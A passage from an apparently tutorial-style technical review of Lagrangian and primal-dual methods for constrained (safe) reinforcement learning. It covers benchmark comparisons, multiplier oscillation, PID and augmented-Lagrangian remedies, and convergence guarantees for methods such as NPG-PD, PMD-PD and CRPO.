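| Hopper | 26% | 1138.5 | 15.7% | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | 28.5% | 1151.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1547.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1031.5 | 16.6% | 1012.2 |

The fixed penalty is too weak for Swimmer and Humanoid, and so strong for HalfCheetah that the robot earns no reward. This supports the argument for adapting λ. RCPO keeps torque near the limit in five of the six tasks, though slightly over it in three of those. It fails badly on Walker2d, where an agent trained with no penalty used 24.6 per cent torque, which is within the limit, and earned a reward of 3364.1.

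The robot experiments also depart from the theorem, which requires the multiplier's learning rate to approach zero. The rate starts at 5 × 10⁻⁷, 600 times smaller than the actor's, and each decay step multiplies it by 1 − 10⁻⁹. Even if it decayed at each of the million training steps, it would fall by only 0.1 per cent in total.

### PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian

The versions that became standard baselines come from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which added a multiplier to two popular algorithms that keep each new policy close to the old one. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits a statistical distance between the two policies. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, commonly 20 per cent. The Lagrangian versions of both algorithms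 change only the objective.

The same paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty give 18 constrained environments. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, episodes last 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 25 per episode. The two simpler robots, Point and Car, trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment.

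Ray and colleagues compared the Lagrangian methods with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which computes a new penalty coefficient from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. Violation is the excess over the budget at the end of training, and cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
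|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but it exceeded the cost budget by more than half as much as PPO did. The Lagrangian methods won because the study ranked any agent within budget above any agent over it. This result contradicted the original CPO paper, whose lead author, Achiam, also co-wrote this study. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors in their environments, which they inferred were harder than the ones used in earlier tests of CPO.

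Much of the Lagrangian methods' compliance came with a large loss of return. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054, although the same robot learned to walk well without constraints. A robot can comply by barely moving, because it then touches few hazards. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and cautioned that the results might not show any algorithm at its best.

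Spoor and colleagues later varied the budget and used more seeds, training PPO-Lagrangian with ten seeds on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They also trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between return and cost. On the Point robot's goal task with a budget of 25, the standard update reached a return of 22.8 at a cost of 25.5, and the fixed multiplier chosen for that budget reached 23.8 at the same cost. Adapting λ in a single run came close to the result of searching over 25 values.

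In three of the four navigation tasks, the average cost under the standard update ended slightly above 25. With a budget of 10, the average cost was within the limit in all four tasks, but the return on the goal task fell to 6.6. Spoor and colleagues compared the standard update with one based on a control-theory rule and found that neither was consistently better and that the ranking depended on the budget. They did not rerun CPO, so their results give more reason to question testing at a single budget than to revise the 2019 ranking.

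### The settings that matter in code

The budget of 25 survives as the example setting in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another open-source library. The example starts λ at 0.001, sets its learning rate to 0.035 and supposes that the agent's average episode cost is 50. The update rule in step 4 would give

λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876.

However, SafePO updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of recent gradients by a running measure of their size. On the first update both quantities reflect a single gradient, of size 25, so their ratio has size 1 and the step equals the learning rate:

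λ ≈ 0.001 + 0.035 = 0.036.

A reader could easily miss this in the related library OmniSafe. The comments in its source code give the plain rule, but the code passes the loss −λ(Ĉ − d) to whichever optimiser the user has selected and then clips λ at zero.

The difference matters for the policy. Both libraries train the actor on

(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

The division turns the two weights into shares that add up to 1, so a large multiplier does not produce enormous policy updates. It does not change which policy is best at a given λ. At λ = 1 reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 9 cost has 90 per cent of the weight. An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.5 has a combined advantage of 1.88 at λ = 0.036 and 0.37 at λ = 0.876. Once λ exceeds 4/3, the combined advantage is negative and training makes the action less likely.

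With Adam, the first update changes λ by about 0.035 whether the agent is over budget by 1 or by 500. If the excess stays constant, every later update is about the same size, so λ needs 29 updates to pass 1, while the plain rule would need two. With batches of 20,000 steps, as in one of OmniSafe's example configurations, 29 updates take 580,000 training steps, during which cost has less weight than reward.

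According to OmniSafe's guide, a large initial multiplier or learning rate can leave the agent with little reward, and small ones can let it break the constraint. The learning rates of the actor and the multiplier are not directly comparable. SafePO's rate for λ is over 100 times the actor's rate of 0.0003, the reverse of RCPO's ordering. But the multiplier is updated once per batch, while the actor can take more than 300 small steps in one pass through 20,000 samples split into groups of 64. How far the policy adapts between changes of λ depends on both the actor's learning rate and the number of steps it takes.

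Adam also delays the multiplier's response when the cost crosses the budget. Suppose the agent has been over budget by 25 for a long time and then drops to 25 under. With Adam's usual settings, the running average of the gradients keeps its old sign for six more updates, so λ keeps rising even though the agent is now under budget.

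## Why do the updates oscillate, and what steadies them?

The optimiser's delay is only one reason why a multiplier overshoots. The two-action example oscillates without noise or a neural network, even if the agent immediately finds the best policy for each multiplier.

### A run that never settles

Keep the budget at 0.3, start at λ = 0.005 and use a step size of 0.1. At each step the agent follows the policy that maximises the Lagrangian, which is "always fast" when λ is below 1 and "always slow" when it is above 1. "Always fast" exceeds the budget by 0.7, so λ rises by 0.07. "Always slow" stays 0.3 under it, so λ falls by 0.03. After 14 steps λ has climbed to 0.985, and the run continues like this:

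| Step | λ | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.985 | always fast |
| 15 | 1.055 | always slow |
| 16 | 1.025 | always slow |
| 17 | 0.995 | always fast |
| 18 | 1.065 | always slow |
| 19 | 1.035 | always slow |
| 20 | 1.005 | always slow |
| 21 | 0.975 | always fast |
| 22 | 1.045 | always slow |
| 23 | 1.015 | always slow |
| 24 | 0.985 | always fast |

Step 24 is the same as step 14, so the run repeats every ten steps. The agent goes fast in 3 of every 10 steps, and its average cost and reward are both 0.3, the best the budget allows. But it never follows the optimal policy, p = 0.3. Stopping training at step 21 gives a policy whose cost is more than three times the budget, and stopping at step 22 gives one that earns no reward.

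Over one cycle, λ changes by the step size times the total excess cost. Since λ ends the cycle where it began, the total excess is zero, so the average cost meets the budget. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 1, but the policy still jumps between the same two extremes.

### The right price does not select the right policy

All policies have the same Lagrangian value at the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, so even an agent that knows this multiplier has no reason to choose p = 0.3 over any other p.

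Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ⋆, but other policies may maximise it too, and some of those exceed the budget or earn too little reward. Such ties must occur whenever the constrained problem has only randomised solutions, because some deterministic policy always maximises the Lagrangian at λ⋆.

One example is a monitoring task with a middle location and two sites. From the middle the agent must go to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or return to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. Flipping a fair coin at every choice solves the problem. Each site has a multiplier that acts as a reward for time spent there. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy is to return to the middle at every opportunity. If one is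 above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy is to stay at that site for good. If both equal 1, all policies are equally good.

The tie remains even with a better rule for finding λ⋆, but an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, breaks it. A later section covers the convergence proofs for this method and for optimistic updates.

### Policies that change gradually

In practice the policy moves in small steps instead of jumping to a best reply. The example still oscillates, but now because λ lags behind p. Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 1, and both step sizes are 0.1. The cost is over budget, so λ rises above 1 and pushes p down. λ keeps rising until p gets back to 0.3, so it is at its peak there and p continues to fall. λ then starts to fall, but it drops below 1 only when p is near its lowest point.

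The pair (p, λ) circles the solution (0.3, 1), like a frictionless pendulum swinging about its resting point. Because the steps are finite, each simultaneous update also multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, so the swing grows by more than a third over one full turn of about 63 steps. Platt and Barr described this second-order behaviour for constrained neural networks in 1988.

### PID control

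Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Applied to the multiplier, with eₖ = C(πₖ) − d for the excess cost, it sets

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, K_P eₖ + K_I Iₖ + K_D Dₖ),

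where Iₖ = max(0, Iₖ₋₁ + eₖ) is the accumulated excess and Dₖ = max(0, C(πₖ) − C(πₖ₋₁)) is the latest rise in cost. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D are constants that the designer chooses. With K_P = K_D = 0 the rule reduces to the plain update with step size K_I, so the plain update is pure integral control.

The proportional term damps the oscillation. In the example, it adds to λ while p is above 0.3, and that addition disappears as soon as p returns to 0.3, so λ no longer peaks at that moment. With K_I = 0.1 and K_P = 1, the swings shrink by nearly 5 per cent per step, whereas under the plain update they grow by 0.5 per cent. The values settle at p = 0.3 and λ = 1. The derivative term raises λ when cost is climbing, even before cost reaches the budget.

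PID control relies on a policy that changes gradually and can be random. If an agent always switches to a deterministic best response, its cost is 0 or 1 at every multiplier, so no choice of gains can hold the cost at 0.3.

*Predictive Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) replaces the PID rule with model predictive control, which forecasts how the policy will respond to a multiplier over the next few updates and picks the multiplier with the smallest forecast violation. In the example, the one-step forecast is that p will change by 0.1(1 − λ), so the multiplier that brings p to 0.3 is λ = 1 + 10(p − 0.3). From p = 0.35 this gives λ = 1.5, and the next policy has p = 0.3 exactly. But the method is steady only if it models the learning process accurately. If the policy moves twice as far as forecast, p alternates between 0.35 and 0.25 forever.

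### Automatic updates against the best fixed multiplier

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses four navigation tasks, in which the Point robot circles, reaches a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. It is a counterpart to the eight-task study by Spoor and colleagues described earlier.

Here too Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers per task. They took the multiplier at which the cost curve crosses the budget of 25 as the best fixed value. This value rose with difficulty from circling to buttons, then dropped for pushing, the hardest task. Return fell further at multipliers above the best value. A designer therefore cannot reuse a good multiplier from one task on another, although part of the variation may arise because the rewards were not rescaled to a common size.

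They also trained agents using the automatic update with six budgets between 10 and 200. Final costs approached each budget, and tighter budgets generally meant lower returns. Return plotted against cost was almost a straight line in all four tasks. Spoor and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the tasks, since they expected a curved frontier. The result resembles the two-action example, where the frontier is exactly straight and all policies on it tie when λ equals its slope. Near such a frontier, a small change in λ can produce a large change in cost, which fits the sensitivity they measured.

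The automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier on the circling and goal tasks and earned more reward on the button and pushing tasks. The learning curves suggest that this is because an automatic run starts with λ near zero and learns the task before reducing its cost, while a run at the best fixed value penalizes cost from the beginning. Spoor and colleagues leave open whether automatic updates have this advantage in general.

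The four-task study also compared the plain update with PID control, using K_P = K_I = 0.0001, K_D = 0 and six seeds. The table gives the best return achieved while the cost was within the budget of 25, and the share of training steps that were over budget after the cost first reached that limit.

| Task | Plain: best return | Plain: over budget | PID: best return | PID: over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
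| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never reached | limit never reached |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PID gave a visibly smoother multiplier on every task but reduced violations on only two. Its small controller gains may explain both the smoothness and the failure on the goal task. When the cost stays 25 above its limit, the integral term adds 0.0025 to λ per batch, while the plain update adds about 0.035 even with Adam. PID's multiplier therefore changed at least 14 times more slowly, and a multiplier that changes slowly is smooth with or without a proportional term.

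Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains. They tested only one setting of the gains and leave open how to choose them. They also question whether violations during training should matter much for Lagrangian methods, since a designer can deploy the best policy saved during a run. This works when training happens in simulation, but a robot that learns in the real world actually commits those violations.

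### Augmented Lagrangians

PID control changes how the multiplier moves. An augmented Lagrangian changes the objective itself, by adding a quadratic penalty with strength ρ:

L_ρ(π, λ) = R(π) − (1/2ρ) ( max(0, λ + ρ(C(π) − d))² − λ² ).

The policy's gradient is the same as for an ordinary Lagrangian with the effective multiplier max(0, λ + ρ(C(π) − d)). Cost above the budget raises this effective multiplier before λ is updated, and cost slightly below the budget lowers it. After each policy update, the same formula gives the new λ, so ρ is also the step size for λ.

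This breaks the tie in the two-action example. At λ = 1, the augmented Lagrangian has a single maximum at p = 0.3, because moving away from the budget in either direction now lowers its value quadratically. At other multipliers, the maximum is at p = 0.3 + (1 − λ)/ρ, clipped to between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.1 and a starting λ of 0.005, the first 14 steps are the same as in the run above. At step 14, where λ = 0.985, the best reply is p = 0.45 rather than "always fast". The excess of 0.15 raises λ to exactly 1, and the agent follows the optimal policy from step 15 on. With ρ = 1, it reaches that policy after two multiplier updates.

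One drawback is that the penalty depends on the square of the expected cost, so the agent cannot find the best policy by solving one ordinary decision process with reward r − λc. Gradient methods avoid this because they need only the current weight on the cost. Another drawback is that this weight includes ρ times the measured excess, so any measurement error enters the policy update directly. Belouadah and colleagues add that a single ρ controls both the penalty and the growth of the multiplier, which can make λ grow too fast in deep reinforcement learning and bring the oscillation back.

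### Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization

In their own method, CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues separate the two roles and adjust the penalty to how strongly the cost responds to the policy's parameters. They start from the smallest parameter change that removes a fraction α of the excess. If g = C(π) − d is the excess and ∇g its gradient in the parameters, a linear approximation gives

Δθ = −α g ∇g / ‖∇g‖².

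Where the cost is steep, a short step is enough and a long one would overshoot. Where it is flat, the policy has to move further. CSPO turns this into a penalty of (α/2) w max(0, g)² with w = 1/(‖∇g‖² + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The policy then trains with the price

λ + α w max(0, g),

while λ follows the plain update.

To see the effect of w, suppose a parameter θ controls p through the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), whose slope is p(1 − p). Let α = 0.3. At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.25, so w is 16 and the excess of 0.2 adds 0.96 to the multiplier. At p = 0.9 the slope is only 0.09, so w is about 123 and the excess of 0.6 adds about 22. An agent that is almost certain to go fast responds weakly to any multiplier, so CSPO compensates by raising it. The code limits and smooths w because a noisy gradient close to zero would otherwise make the multiplier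 enormous.

The penalty is zero for policies within the budget, so CSPO has the same first-order solutions as the original constrained problem. For the same reason, it doesn't break the tie among those policies. In the example, at λ = 1, every policy with p above 0.3 now scores lower, but all policies with p from 0 to 0.3 still score the same.

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine tasks with a cost budget of 25, five seeds and 10 million training steps. The table gives the average return near the end of training, with the average cost in brackets. Each average uses only the middle half of the results.

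| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3134 (24.3) | 3190 (25.3) | 3232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 6415 (25.5) | 6417 (26.4) | 6497 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 1841 (24.6) | 2798 (24.2) | 2008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1579 (21.4) | 1692 (7.1) |
| Swimmer | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) | 91 (4.8) |
| Car, buttons | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.70 (23.4) |
| Car, goal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |
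| Point, buttons | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| Point, goal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |

CSPO is the only one of the three that stays within budget on every task. Where its return is higher, the margin is often small, and on Swimmer the uncertainty of ±56 is too large to rank the methods. On HalfCheetah, PID's return is about 40 per cent higher than CSPO's within the same budget. PID does well on the running robots but loses most of the return on the navigation tasks, which again suggests that its gains do not transfer between problems.

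Belouadah and colleagues also counted how many batches an agent needed to get back within budget after a violation. On the Point robot's goal task, the average was 3.1 for CSPO, 4.1 for APPO (an augmented-Lagrangian method), 6.5 for PID and 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks, and APPO on the other three (Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah). PID recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven tasks, but it also had more violations than PPO-Lagrangian on seven.

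CSPO used α = 0.85 for the running robots and 0.3 for navigation, while APPO used a penalty factor of 0.2 on all tasks. The comparison between them therefore does not isolate the benefit of scaling by the gradient, although the paper presents it that way. A version of CSPO that sets α automatically from the size of the violation recovered about as well but did not consistently improve the return.

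### Matching the policy's learning rate to the multiplier

The multiplier λ also affects how large a policy update can safely be. If the reward gradient changes at a rate of at most L_R as the parameters change, and the cost gradient at a rate of at most L_C, the Lagrangian's gradient can change at a rate of up to L_R + λL_C. A learning rate that suits a small λ can therefore be too large for a large one.

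Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first confirmed this with fixed multipliers. On a task in which a simulated car must run within a cost limit, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, and the reverse held at λ = 5. They then derived two rules for the policy's learning rate,

η = H₁ / (λ + H₂) and η = H₁ / (λ + H₂)²,

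where H₁ and H₂ are constants that differ between the rules. With their settings for the first rule, H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the rate falls from 0.00025 at λ = 1 to 0.000125 at λ = 5. The division by 1 + λ in SafePO and OmniSafe resembles this rule, but it rescales the gradient, and an optimiser such as Adam largely cancels a rescaling that changes slowly.

The analysis also separates the sources of error in the multiplier. Let η_λ be the multiplier's step size and G a bound on the excess cost. After K updates, the best multiplier found so far has a dual value within

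(λ₀ − λ⋆)² / (2η_λK) + η_λG²/2 + (average policy error)

of the optimum. More training removes the starting error, but the second term remains unless the designer reduces the step size. The third term measures how far each policy update falls short of the best reply, and the adaptive learning rates are meant to reduce it. To derive them, Chen and colleagues assume that the problem is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, which they acknowledge is generally false in reinforcement learning.

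Their experiments covered four tasks with a budget of 10 and five seeds, and all used PID updates for the multiplier. The adaptive rules beat every constant learning rate on two tasks and performed about as well as the best constant rate on the other two. To test robustness, they multiplied the learning rates on the car task by factors from 0.2 to 4, giving eight settings. The average return was 514 with a constant rate, 529 with the first adaptive rule and 531 with the second. The spread across settings fell from 41 with the constant rate to about 15 with the adaptive rules. Most of the difference came from the smallest learning rate, where the constant version's return was only 421.

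The adaptive rules did not improve compliance. The average cost was within budget in five of the eight settings with a constant rate, in four with the first rule and in five with the second. They make the choice of learning rate less critical for return, but do not by themselves keep the agent within its budget.

### One multiplier for every state

Some problems require the agent to meet the budget from every starting state, not just on average. Each state then needs its own multiplier λ(s), and when there are too many states to list, a second neural network has to output the multipliers. Each λ(s) can overshoot just as a single multiplier does. The network adds further instability because it shares parameters across states, so an update that raises the multiplier in one state also changes it in others that may already be under budget. If no policy can meet the budget from some state, the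 multiplier there grows without bound, and the shared parameters can spread this growth to neighbouring states.

### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the oscillation and use it. Their method trains one policy that takes both the state and the multiplier λ as inputs and learns the best response to every multiplier in a chosen range. During training, the algorithm samples values of λ instead of adjusting λ to meet the budget, and trains the policy on the corresponding Lagrangian reward.

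The multiplier update runs after training, while the agent is in use. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps with the current λ, measures its cost, updates λ by the plain rule, then repeats. In the two-action example, the trained policy would be "go fast if λ is below 1, otherwise go slow", and running it would reproduce the ten-step cycle. The agent would go fast 30 per cent of the time without choosing at random, because λ tracks how far its past cost has exceeded the limit.

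The theorem behind the method assumes Slater's condition, bounded costs, exact best replies and unbiased cost measurements. Under these assumptions, the agent's long-run average cost meets the budget with probability one, and its long-run average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the multiplier's step size and B bounds the excess cost in a single step. In the example, η = 0.1 and B = 0.7, so the bound on the loss in average reward is 0.0245. The actual loss over a full cycle is zero.

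A standard primal-dual run on the monitoring task also switches between policies and meets the requirements on average, but it has to relearn each policy after λ crosses the threshold. In one run, λ passed 1 after about 382,000 batches of ten steps, but the policy didn't switch until about batch 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime. The augmented policy switched in the same batch that λ crossed the threshold, because it had already learned what to do on either side.

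Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tried the method on a larger monitoring problem, where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. This was a fairly easy test, because the requirements took up only half of the agent's time and there was no separate reward to maximise.

The method needs a reliable measurement of cost for as long as the agent operates, and its guarantee covers only the long-run average. In the ten-step cycle, the agent is going fast at full cost at step 21, which would violate a limit that applied to every short period.

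## What is guaranteed for the average of the policies?

In the ten-step cycle, the average reward and the average cost were exactly right, although no single policy was. The standard convergence theorems for primal-dual methods concern averages of this kind. If training produces the policies π₀, …, π_{T−1}, let

R̄ = (1/T) Σ R(πₜ) and C̄ = (1/T) Σ C(πₜ).

The theorems bound the reward shortfall, R⋆ − R̄, and the constraint excess, max(0, C̄ − d). Both bounds shrink towards zero as T grows.

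The excess is zero whenever the average cost is within budget, so policies under budget can offset policies over it. In the ten-step cycle, counting only the steps over budget would give an average excess of 0.7 × 3/10 = 0.21 instead of zero.

### A policy that attains the averages

A mixture policy draws one of the T stored policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Its expected reward is R̄ and its expected cost is C̄, so the bounds apply to it.

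In a discounted problem, some ordinary policy has the average of the occupancy measures ρₜ, and therefore the same two values:

π′(a | s) = Σₜ ρₜ(s, a) / Σₜ ρₜ(s), where ρₜ(s) = Σₐ ρₜ(s, a).

In each state, this formula gives more weight to the policies that visit it more often. One can compute π′ exactly in a small problem with known transition probabilities. But when the policies are neural networks that take camera images as input, nobody knows how often each past policy would visit a given state.

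Averaging the networks' weights is much easier but gives a different policy. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of "fast" through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the run spends 70 per cent of its time at θ = 5 and 30 per cent at θ = −5. The mixture chooses "fast" about 70 per cent of the time. The average parameter is θ = 2, which gives p = 0.88 and exceeds a budget of 0.7. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the set of feasible parameters need not be convex, so the average of two feasible networks can be infeasible.

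### Two players with low regret

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In round t, one player picks the policy πₜ and wants the Lagrangian to be large, while the other picks the multiplier λₜ and wants it to be small. A player's regret is how much better it would have done over the whole run with one fixed choice. Suppose that, per round, the policy player's regret against the optimal policy π⋆ is at most a, and the multiplier player's regret against a fixed λ is at most b:

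(1/T) Σ [L(π⋆, λₜ) − L(πₜ, λₜ)] ≤ a,

(1/T) Σ [L(πₜ, λₜ) − L(πₜ, λ)] ≤ b.

Adding the two lines cancels L(πₜ, λₜ). Since π⋆ is within budget, L(π⋆, λₜ) is at least R⋆, and therefore

R⋆ − R̄ + λ (C̄ − d) ≤ a + b.

Setting λ = 0 bounds the reward shortfall. Bounding the excess is harder, because policies that exceed the budget can earn more than R⋆, which makes R⋆ − R̄ negative. At λ = λ⋆, this term can cancel λ⋆(C̄ − d) exactly. In the two-action example with budget 0.3, "always fast" has R⋆ − R̄ = −0.7 and λ⋆(C̄ − d) = 0.7, so the left-hand side is zero even though the agent is far over budget.

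The solution is to let λ range up to some Λ above λ⋆. Strong duality limits what overspending can earn, since R̄ ≤ R⋆ + λ⋆(C̄ − d). Combining this with the inequality above at λ = Λ gives

C̄ − d ≤ (a + b) / (Λ − λ⋆).

Ding and colleagues take Λ to be at least 2λ⋆, so the excess is at most 2(a + b)/Λ.

For the plain multiplier update, clipped to the range from 0 to Λ, tracking the squared distance between λₜ and the fixed λ gives the first two terms of Chen and colleagues' bound, with step size η_λ and excess costs of size at most G:

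b = (λ₀ − λ)² / (2η_λT) + η_λG²/2.

With a step size proportional to 1/√T, both terms are of order 1/√T. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) reports that its method converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, at rate 1/T, when the step size is constant, and converges to the optimum at rate log(T)/√T when the step size decreases.

We can check this with the two-action example, using λ₀ = 0, Λ = 2, T = 10,000 and η_λ = 0.01. An agent that always plays the best reply has no regret, so a = 0. The bound on the excess is 0.02 + 0.00245, or about 0.022. The actual excess is about 0.01, all of it from the start of the run, when λ is still climbing to 1.

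*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) also uses best replies and notes that any multiplier update whose total regret grows more slowly than T can replace gradient descent in the argument.

### Natural policy gradient primal-dual

Computing a best reply means solving a whole decision problem in every round. Ding, Zhang, Başar and Jovanović showed in 2020 that one gradient step per round is enough, if it is the right kind of step. Their method, natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD), uses a gradient that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, not the parameters. The policy has one parameter for each state-action pair, and a softmax function turns these into probabilities. The update then becomes

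πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s) exp( η_θ (A_R(s, a) − λₜA_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ).

This is the multiplicative weights rule from online learning, applied separately in every state. In the two-action example with γ = 0 and η_θ = 2 log 2, each update multiplies the odds of "fast" by 4^(1−λ). At λ = 0.5 the odds double, so p rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The rule has low regret although the reward is not concave in the policy. The gap between π⋆ and πₜ in priced reward equals πₜ's average advantage over the states and actions that π⋆ visits, divided by 1 − γ. The visiting frequencies belong to π⋆ and stay the same throughout training, so low regret in each state adds up to low regret overall. The extended 2022 paper bounds the policy player's regret per round by

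a = log|A| / (η_θT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + 2η_λ/(1 − γ)³,

where |A| is the number of actions. The last term arises because the multiplier keeps moving while the policy adapts.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, exact values for every policy, and Slater's condition with a known slack ξ, which sets Λ = 2/((1 − γ)ξ). With η_θ = 2 log|A| and η_λ = 2(1 − γ)/√T,

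R⋆ − R̄ ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)²√T),

max(0, C̄ − d) ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)²√T).

Ding and colleagues call the result "dimension-free" because neither bound contains the number of states or actions. Their bound for the ordinary policy gradient is of order T^(−1/4) and grows in proportion to both numbers. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), however, lists NPG-PD's guarantee as dimension-dependent. The bounds above support the "dimension-free" label for the number of iterations, but each iteration still needs an advantage for every state-action pair, so the total work grows with the number of states and actions.

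The number of iterations needed for the guarantee depends strongly on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 takes 4.9 billion iterations. The theorem shows that the method converges to the global optimum, but it isn't useful for deciding how long to train.

A designer can also remove the average excess by training with a slightly smaller budget, d − δ. This lowers the best reward by at most δ(R⋆ − R(π̃))/ξ, which follows from mixing the optimal policy with the Slater policy π̃. Ding and colleagues use a δ that shrinks with the target error, so the order of the reward bound does not change.

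### Faster rates

There was good reason to think that 1/√T was the limit, because gradient methods cannot in general converge faster than that on functions with kinks, even with exact best replies. With finitely many states and actions, the dual function has kinks where its linear pieces meet, as at λ = 1 in the two-action example.

*Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless reaches log(T)/T for both quantities. Its algorithm, PMD-PD, trains the policy with the multiplier λₖ + η_λeₖ, where eₖ is the latest excess cost, so the multiplier responds immediately, as in an augmented Lagrangian. It also penalises the policy for moving away from the previous one, which stops it from jumping between extremes at a kink. Because the penalty is relative to the previous policy rather than a fixed random one, it fades as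 the policies settle and does not shift the solution. Each multiplier update needs roughly log T policy steps, which accounts for the logarithm in the rate. The algorithm does not need to know the slack.

*Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) obtained a similar rate by smoothing both the policy problem and the dual. Liu and colleagues object that its analysis assumes every policy keeps returning to every state, which poorly fits safety problems where the agent should never enter some states.

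On a random problem with 20 states and 10 actions, PMD-PD's errors fell almost in proportion to 1/T, while NPG-PD's reward shortfall fell like 1/√T. PMD-PD took one policy step per multiplier update in this test, fewer than its theorem requires. The theoretical advantage is less clear for long horizons, because the bound on PMD-PD's shortfall contains 1/(1 − γ)⁵. At γ = 0.99, PMD-PD's bound drops below NPG-PD's only after about 20 billion iterations, ignoring logarithms and an unspecified constant.

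### CRPO: switching without a multiplier

The regret argument also works without a Lagrange multiplier. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) proves this for the method that RRPO adapts, which switches between steps to raise the reward and steps to lower a cost. CRPO takes a reward step only if every estimated cost is within its budget plus a tolerance, and it stores each policy that passes this check. At the end it returns one of the stored policies at random.

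In the two-action example, suppose the agent starts at p = 0.52, each step changes p by 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.05. It moves to 0.42 and then 0.32, stores that policy, steps back up to 0.42, and so on. Every stored policy has p = 0.32.

The proof tracks the distance between the current policy and π⋆. A cost step happens only when the current policy's cost exceeds that of π⋆ by at least the tolerance, so each one brings the policy closer to π⋆ by at least a fixed amount, apart from a small error due to the step size. Since the starting distance is finite, either the algorithm stores a large share of its policies and their average shortfall is small, or the cost steps account for so much of the reduction in distance that the stored policies earn at least R⋆ on average.

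The reward shortfall and the cost excess are again of order 1/√T. The reward guarantee holds only on average, but the cost guarantee is stronger than a primal-dual method's because every stored policy, not just the average, is within the tolerance, up to estimation error.

| Method | Order of both bounds | Bound grows with the number of states | Needs to know the slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient, primal-dual | T^(−1/4) | yes | yes |
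| NPG-PD | T^(−1/2) | no | yes |
| PMD-PD | log(T)/T | no | no |
| CRPO | T^(−1/2) | yes | no |

The comparison is slightly unfair to CRPO, whose theorem allows for errors in estimating the values, while the other three assume exact values.

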